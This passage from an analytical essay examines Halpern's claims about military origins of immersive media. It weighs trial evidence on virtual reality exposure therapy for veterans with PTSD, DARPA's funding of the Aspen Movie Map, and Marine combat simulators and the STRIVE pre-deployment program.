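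She compares this with therapies that came out of feminism and the protests against the Vietnam War. The psychiatrist Robert J. Lifton held that veterans who had experienced atrocity could heal only through a life of activism, which included telling the public what they had seen. Judith Herman, a feminist psychotherapist, sees the therapist as a witness who cannot morally stay neutral. By contrast, at a course in prolonged exposure that Brandt attended, a trainer advised therapists to discourage patients from playing their recordings to loved ones, because the loved ones might have no therapist of their own. This advice is considerate, but it also keeps the testimony inside the clinic.

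Some of the narrowing happens before the patient starts talking, when each patient settles on one event to recount. David Morris, who wrote a memoir about his PTSD, picked a helicopter flight under fire over Fallujah because it was easy to narrate, although other "moments of moral chaos" haunted him. He grew agitated and suicidal, his therapist urged him to keep to the protocol, and he quit. One memoir can't show how often this happens. The software limits the choice further. Users of Bravemind cannot kill anyone in it, so a soldier whose worst memory is of shooting a civilian will not find that scene. Difede and colleagues admitted only people whose trauma matched the available simulations. Cohen Ibañez similarly complains that the treatment assumes trauma consists of fear and neglects guilt and shame.

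This argument has good replies. Brandt concedes that most therapists work unsupervised, and that one who wanted to hear a patient's story as political testimony could do so and still call it prolonged exposure. She also admits that therapists who see themselves as witnesses can put ideas into patients' heads. The anthropologist Allan Young described group therapy in which Vietnam veterans learned to blame combat for their homelessness and unemployment, though American society was partly responsible for both. A clinician could add that a patient may just want the nightmares to stop, and that someone who can describe an ambush without panicking is better able to testify about it.

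Even so, Brandt's narrower claim seems right to me as a reading of the protocol, and it is the part of Halpern's claim that still stands. Patients tell their stories at length, but the method makes no particular use of what they say about the war. Therapy on a screen doesn't have to work this way. Brandt describes an Iraqi village that the game developer Jacquelyn Ford Morie built in the online world *Second Life*, where a veteran and a therapist could walk together with neither in control. Veterans could also leave behind a figure that played a story recorded in their own voice.

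Halpern also overstates the contrast with psychoanalysis. She writes that the patient has no encounter with another person, but a therapist is there throughout. Tuvia Peri, a psychologist at Bar-Ilan University, discusses the importance of face-to-face relationships in exposure therapy and tries to combine emotional attunement with theories of learning. If he is right, the encounter with the therapist may be part of what helps, and a headset that covers half the patient's face could be a drawback. In *Behind the Curtain*, Haaken and Stadick use psychoanalytic film criticism to attack the virtual reality programme as "technology fetishism", an objection that doesn't depend on the patient being silent.

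### Results with and without the headset

*Development and early evaluation of the Virtual Iraq/Afghanistan exposure therapy system* summarises an early open trial in which 16 of the 20 people who finished treatment no longer met the criteria for PTSD on a military checklist. That figure excludes anyone who dropped out, and an open trial can't show whether the headset contributed anything.

A randomised trial with 162 active-duty soldiers, published in 2016, was a much better test. The soldiers received ten sessions of standard prolonged exposure, ten with the headset, or a place on a waiting list, and the assessors did not know who had received what. Both treatments reduced symptoms more than waiting did. The headset showed no advantage at the end of treatment, although the researchers had expected one. Three and six months later, the soldiers given standard exposure had improved significantly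 more than those given the headset, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves some caution. Dropout was high in both treatment groups, at 44 per cent with the headset and 41 per cent without.

Difede and colleagues randomised 192 service members and veterans, who started with an average score of 73 on a PTSD scale from 0 to 136. Scores fell by about the same amount with the virtual reality headset (20.0 points) as without it (21.2 points). Most participants had said they would prefer the headset, but their preference was unrelated to how well they did.

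An exploratory analysis suggested that depression affected which treatment worked better (p = 0.045, which the abstract misprints as 0.45). Depressed patients did 3.5 points better with the headset than without it, while the others did 8.9 points better without it. The benefit for depressed patients is small, since the researchers had planned the trial around 9 points as the smallest clinically meaningful difference. They speculate that moving through a virtual world makes depressed patients more active.

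These results count against Halpern's account of the screen. Patients in standard prolonged exposure had no screen, only their own words, and they did about as well as patients in virtual reality therapy. In the soldiers' trial they perhaps did better in the long run. If the therapy worked because the pictures re-routed signals, patients without the pictures should have done worse.

The trial by Difede and colleagues was also a rough test of the conditioning theory. About half the participants took D-cycloserine, a drug that helps rodents unlearn fear, and the rest took a placebo. If the therapy only retrained a fear circuit, the drug should have helped. Scores fell by 18.9 points with the drug and 22.1 with the placebo, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suspect that they gave the pill too late, half an hour before the session instead of an hour or more, so the result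 is only weak evidence against the theory.

Halpern's best evidence comes from *Changes in physiological reactivity in response to the trauma memory* (Katz, Norr and colleagues, 2020), which measured the skin response (sweating) of 90 soldiers to their trauma memories. The response weakened after both virtual reality and standard treatment, but only the virtual reality group differed significantly from the waiting list. This doesn't establish that virtual reality worked better than standard treatment, since one comparison can reach significance while the other narrowly misses it. Still, the simulation may calm the body a little more without relieving the disorder any better, which would fit an account in which the screen acts on the nerves.

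Foa led a trial with 366 military personnel in which prolonged exposure spread over eight weeks did not do significantly better than present-centred therapy, where patients work on their current problems without going back over the trauma. This suggests that many patients can improve without retelling the event, though it doesn't prove that the two therapies are equally good. The result is as awkward for Lifton and Herman as it is for Foa, because all three thought that telling the story of the trauma heals.

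Prolonged exposure remains a standard choice, and the 2023 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommends it. But in *Veterans experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies*, Harwood-Gross (2025) writes that only about a third of treated veterans reach remission, and cites one recent study in which 55 per cent of patients dropped out of prolonged exposure.

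Symptom scores can show whether patients suffer less, and comparing treatments can show whether the headset is needed, but neither can show how a patient understands the war. A veteran's score could fall by 20 points because he has come to terms with what he did in Iraq or because he has stopped thinking about it. To test Brandt's claim, researchers would have to compare what patients say about the war early in treatment with what they say at the end. The material for such a study already exists, since therapists record the sessions for patients to take home.

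## How far war shaped the technology

Halpern's chapter presents the military as more than a customer for immersive technology, but it is hard to tell how much more because she does not separate four claims: that the military paid for the technology, that it did so for a military purpose, that this purpose shaped what the designers built, and that people who use the result therefore take part in something warlike. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the others, since the US Army also pays for things that are not warlike, such as dental care.

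### Who wanted the Aspen map

Nobody disputes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the movie map. Robert Mohl, one of the students behind the project, names DARPA's Cybernetics Technology Division as the sponsor in his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Space in the Interactive Movie Map* (1982). Halpern writes that DARPA commissioned the map. In his account for the MIT Media Lab, Naimark writes that the idea came from the students and that Negroponte "found support" for it at DARPA, which sounds less like an order. But Mohl's bibliography lists a final report for DARPA on "experiential mapping" by Kristina Hooper, who worked with the team, and it covers research from July 1977, months before Peter Clay filmed MIT's corridors. DARPA was probably already interested in how people get to know places when the students came to it with a way to film one.

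The usual explanation for DARPA's interest in the map is the 1976 raid in which Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, after training in what Halpern calls a simulated environment. She writes that DARPA wanted to "pre-implant" knowledge of a place in soldiers before they fought there. Manovich (2001) had already told this story, though he misdated the raid to 1973 and described the simulation as a mock-up of an airport. History of Information adds that the Mansfield Amendment required research funded by DARPA to have a military application. If so, someone would have had to give a military reason for the map, whatever the students cared about. In her footnote, Halpern cites Naimark's essay "Aspen the Verb" and an interview with Lippman, but no document from DARPA.

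Lippman told Halpern in 2014 that the map had no geographical purpose and that the group wanted to develop interactive environments and try out videodiscs. Mohl's thesis contradicts him. Its stated objectives include a prototype of the hardware, but also new ways of showing spatial information and research into the mental maps people form. Mohl calls the system a mechanism for "pre-experiencing an unfamiliar locale", which is very close to what Halpern says DARPA wanted. He even opens his first chapter with Lippman's joke that nobody gets from Boston's airport to MIT alone without having made the trip before. Lippman's memory seems too narrow, but an interest in geography doesn't establish an interest in war, and Mohl's own example of someone who needs help is a motorist struggling with a road map.

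If a military purpose had shaped the design, it should have influenced the choice of town, but Mohl says the group picked Aspen because it was small, had clear boundaries and distinctive landmarks, and attracted plenty of first-time visitors to study. Its streets form a regular grid, which he admits made navigation easier. The filming method suits a raid even less. The crew drove down the centre of every street in both directions and filmed every turn at every junction, in three separate seasons. An army couldn't do that in a town it planned to attack by surprise, and an army with that much access would have little need for the film.

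Mohl mentions another movie map that fits Halpern's argument much better, though Halpern doesn't discuss it. In 1978 three researchers published a report, with a title about improving "tactical map performance", on a computer animation of an invented desert town called Dar-el-Mara. Users could not steer through the animation, but its makers needed no access to real streets. Mohl writes that Dar-el-Mara and the MIT corridor film began independently and together prompted the full Aspen system. So the military interest was real and the MIT group knew of work that served it, but the system the group built would have been more useful for tourism than for military purposes.

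### Whether people learned the town

Mohl also tested the idea that DARPA was supposedly funding. Eight people who had never been to Aspen drove around it on screen for an hour on average, then sketched the town. Their sketches were about as detailed as those of ten real visitors, who had typically been there for three and a half days.

Four of the eight later went to Aspen and reported back. Each had to direct a driver to a destination without help, and three did so almost perfectly. One, whom Mohl calls Ben, took a shortcut along a street he had never turned onto on the screen. His brothers had visited several times and kept getting lost, so the family made Ben its guide. Another, Henry, had rated his sense of direction at two out of ten. After his session at MIT he came back to ask how to get out of the building, yet he found his way through Aspen at night with little difficulty.

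The fourth, Kathy, turned left off Main Street when she should have turned right. Mohl blames his own design, because her practice drives had begun in the opposite direction to her actual arrival. She had also memorised her destination as being on the wrong side of a park, and kept looking for it there until the last day of her visit. One of the four, presumably Kathy, judged that the preparation had done more harm than good. An army would have to worry about her case more than about Ben's, because someone with a false memory of a place may not know to ask the way, as someone with no preparation would.

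Mohl's laboratory experiment with 24 people also had mixed results. They repeatedly watched a drive of twenty blocks, and by the fifth viewing they judged landmarks correctly 80 per cent of the time, up from 60. But when Mohl showed them pictures from a similar street nearby, they identified it as unfamiliar only 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The half of the group who had first seen the route drawn on an aerial map did somewhat better with the landmarks, although the task did not require a map. This gives some support to Halpern's view that combining street and overhead views trains perception.

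Mohl's abstract reports "superior way-finding competence in the real setting". Four travellers can't establish that, especially as nobody made the same trip after an hour with a paper map. Still, DARPA's hope was not a foolish one. Mohl himself finished with quite different hopes, for a movie map of seventeenth-century Florence or of the bloodstream, in which students would decide for themselves what to explore. (He did worry that the medium was "so seductive", which is the part of his thesis that Halpern would have liked best.)

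### The war at home

DARPA did not classify the map as secret. Halpern takes this as a sign of a different war, one inside American cities, though the map may simply have been ordinary research. After the assassination of Martin Luther King, riots broke out, white residents left for the suburbs, and politicians and planners spoke of "war" and "crisis". Halpern relies on the historian Jennifer Light, whose *From Warfare to Welfare* follows defence experts who moved from nuclear strategy into city planning. In Halpern's summary, these experts applied their cybernetic methods to cities and helped to produce the talk of crisis that made their services valuable.

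This argument is better than the Entebbe story in one respect, because it doesn't depend on who funded the work. Military habits of thought can reach a planning department through the people it hires and the methods they bring. But Halpern names no defence expert who joined Negroponte's group. Her dates also fit the argument poorly. She follows Aubrey Anable in saying that the urban crisis had dissolved by the 1970s, which would put the Aspen map after the war that is meant to explain it. She also writes that MIT's planners had been investing in behavioural and computational science for three decades, so they must have started long before the riots. The argument works best for the South End experiment, where the conversation was at least about the city's troubles.

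Halpern's account of machine intelligence depends on war even less. She writes that the group began with models of language and translation associated with Marvin Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, and gave them up when they failed. It stopped asking whether machines could be like people and began to ask "how people can become part of machine systems". Negroponte described the goal more warmly, as two intelligent species living together. In Halpern's account, the failure of the earlier models prompted this change, and a group with a purely civilian budget could have made it for the same reason.

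The Infantry Immersion Trainer, which Lucy Suchman describes in *Configuring the Other*, is a clearer case of people as machine parts. It opened in 2007 in a former tomato factory at Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California. Marines with dummy ammunition ran through a copy of an Iraqi town, where they met live actors and projected figures. The design team wanted each Marine to speed up his "Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Loop", the cycle from noticing something to acting on it. Suchman comments that the simulation is meant to make the person inside it reliably machine-like. The trainer's military purpose was written into its specification, which was never the case at Aspen.

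### Training and treatment from one institute

The trainer grew out of work at the Institute for Creative Technologies, which also produced Virtual Iraq. The US Army set up the institute in 1999 with $45 million for five years, to bring together the defence and entertainment industries. The Pentagon was spending more on simulation generally. A plan quoted by the National Academies Press projected that funding for the underlying technologies would rise from $169 million in 1998 to $280 million in 2003.

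The link between training and therapy at the institute is documented. Derby (2016), in *Virtual realities*, traces Virtual Iraq to Full Spectrum Warrior, a commercial game that developers had adapted from Army training software. Albert Rizzo came across the game online, thought "Oh, my God, that's Iraq!" and wanted to run it in a headset as therapy. He contacted Jarrell Pair, a programmer of an earlier treatment simulation called Virtual Vietnam, and they had a prototype by February 2004. The Office of Naval Research then backed the project. Pair was also the lead designer of FlatWorld, a walk-in battle simulation. Suchman recounts that the Marines' trainer developed from it.

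The pictures that Farocki found so similar look alike because some of the same people made them, partly from the same material. Halpern could have used this history, which is much better supported than her suggestion that the therapy descends from Aspen. But Virtual Iraq also had a medical predecessor, Virtual Vietnam, which researchers built in 1997 to treat veterans.

### Trauma before the war

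The strongest support for Halpern's idea that the system produces trauma in advance is a program she doesn't mention. STRIVE (Stress Resilience in Virtual Environments) comes from the same institute, and soldiers use it before they go to war. Friedman and Friedrich describe it in *Virtually Treatable*, a 2018 article that cites Halpern. The soldier wears a headset and goes through one of six combat missions, each ending in a terrible event, such as the death of a child or a squad member. A virtual mentor who looks like a fellow American soldier then steps in and teaches ways of coping with the stress.

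The developers expect this to help for two reasons. The first is latent inhibition, by which they mean that meeting traumatic events first in a safe setting gives some protection later. The second is that training can strengthen resilience, meaning how quickly and how well a person returns to normal after stress. The first reason is questionable. In the standard laboratory version of latent inhibition, an animal meets a signal many times without anything bad happening, and is then slower to learn to fear it. STRIVE pairs the signals with a child's death. If the scene is mild, it may not prepare anyone for the real thing, and if it is truly upsetting, the soldier may start learning the fear early.

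Friedman and Friedrich are more interested in time. As they read Freud, an event can become traumatic only afterwards, through repetition, and nobody can predict what will set the trauma off. STRIVE is built on the assumption that its developers know in advance what will hurt a soldier, and that it will be much the same for everyone. This is close to Halpern's claim that trauma arises between the screen and the nerves, with no outside event. Yet the developers modelled the scenes on events that patients with PTSD often report. The program would make no sense if other soldiers had not seen children die in Iraq, even though the soldier in the headset has not. Friedman and Friedrich work from promotional material and technical papers, and give no results showing whether soldiers who used STRIVE suffered less or more.

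The director of the trainer at Camp Pendleton made a similar promise, saying he wanted to "inoculate" Marines so that a first firefight would be no worse than the last simulation. Suchman doubts that such systems deliver what their makers promise. In one of her examples, an early exercise from the institute, a mother could not hold her injured son because the software drew touching bodies as overlapping edges. In another, a Marine who walked around a projected suicide bomber behind a sofa would see only the edge of the sofa against the wall. Suchman's account suggests that Halpern took the makers' claims too seriously when she wrote of a network in which screens and nerves join seamlessly.

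Whether the training makes people more warlike is less clear than its setting suggests. The Marines' instructors mixed women and children in with the gunmen and corrected trainees who shot them. One Marine who shot a civilian said he was glad it had happened only on the screen. A defender could say that the simulator exists so that such mistakes happen there. Suchman answers that the training still shows war only from the American side and teaches Marines to sort strangers at a glance. She compares it with a 2008 raid on the Afghan village of Azizabad. The American commander of NATO forces first reported five dead women and children, while the Afghan government and the United Nations counted ninety dead civilians. She doesn't say that the soldiers involved had trained in a simulator, so the comparison shows how hard it is to tell civilians from fighters, but not whether a simulator makes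 people better or worse at it.

### What an origin can settle

An obvious objection to Halpern is that a tool's origin doesn't decide how people use it. People who look up a restaurant on a street-level map, for example, are rarely planning a military raid. Halpern's evidence that the Aspen map itself did harm is weak. She quotes Naimark's remark that the town stands for two verbs: "moviemap", to film a place for simulated travel, and "Aspenize", to disrupt a fragile community through tourism and growth. She concludes that the map itself "Aspenizes", but in the lines she quotes these are separate processes, and tourists and developers cause the second.

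Brandt makes a more careful version of the reply. She thinks that Bravemind, Virtual Iraq's successor, brings the care of veterans into line with the interests of the state, but she attributes this role to the treatment protocol that the software was built to deliver, and writes that it is "not determined by the technology itself". She also insists that training and therapy differ despite their similar images, because training shows war to people who haven't been there, while therapy shows it to people who already know it.

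Brandt nevertheless finds that the therapy serves a military purpose, which is partly publicity. Press photographs tend to show a man with a military haircut wearing a headset and leave out the therapist. Readers see an army that looks after its wounded with the same advanced equipment it uses to fight.

Prolonged exposure began as a civilian treatment, which Edna Foa developed for women who had survived sexual assault. The military influenced its use later by choosing to fund it. According to Brandt, military funders wanted treatments that were efficient, backed by trials and easy to spread, and prolonged exposure has received more money for research and training than any other therapy for soldiers with PTSD. Since 2008 the Department of Veterans Affairs has required its clinics to offer it to every veteran who seeks treatment for the condition, so the military's influence can affect veterans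 who have never seen a headset as much as those who wear one every week.
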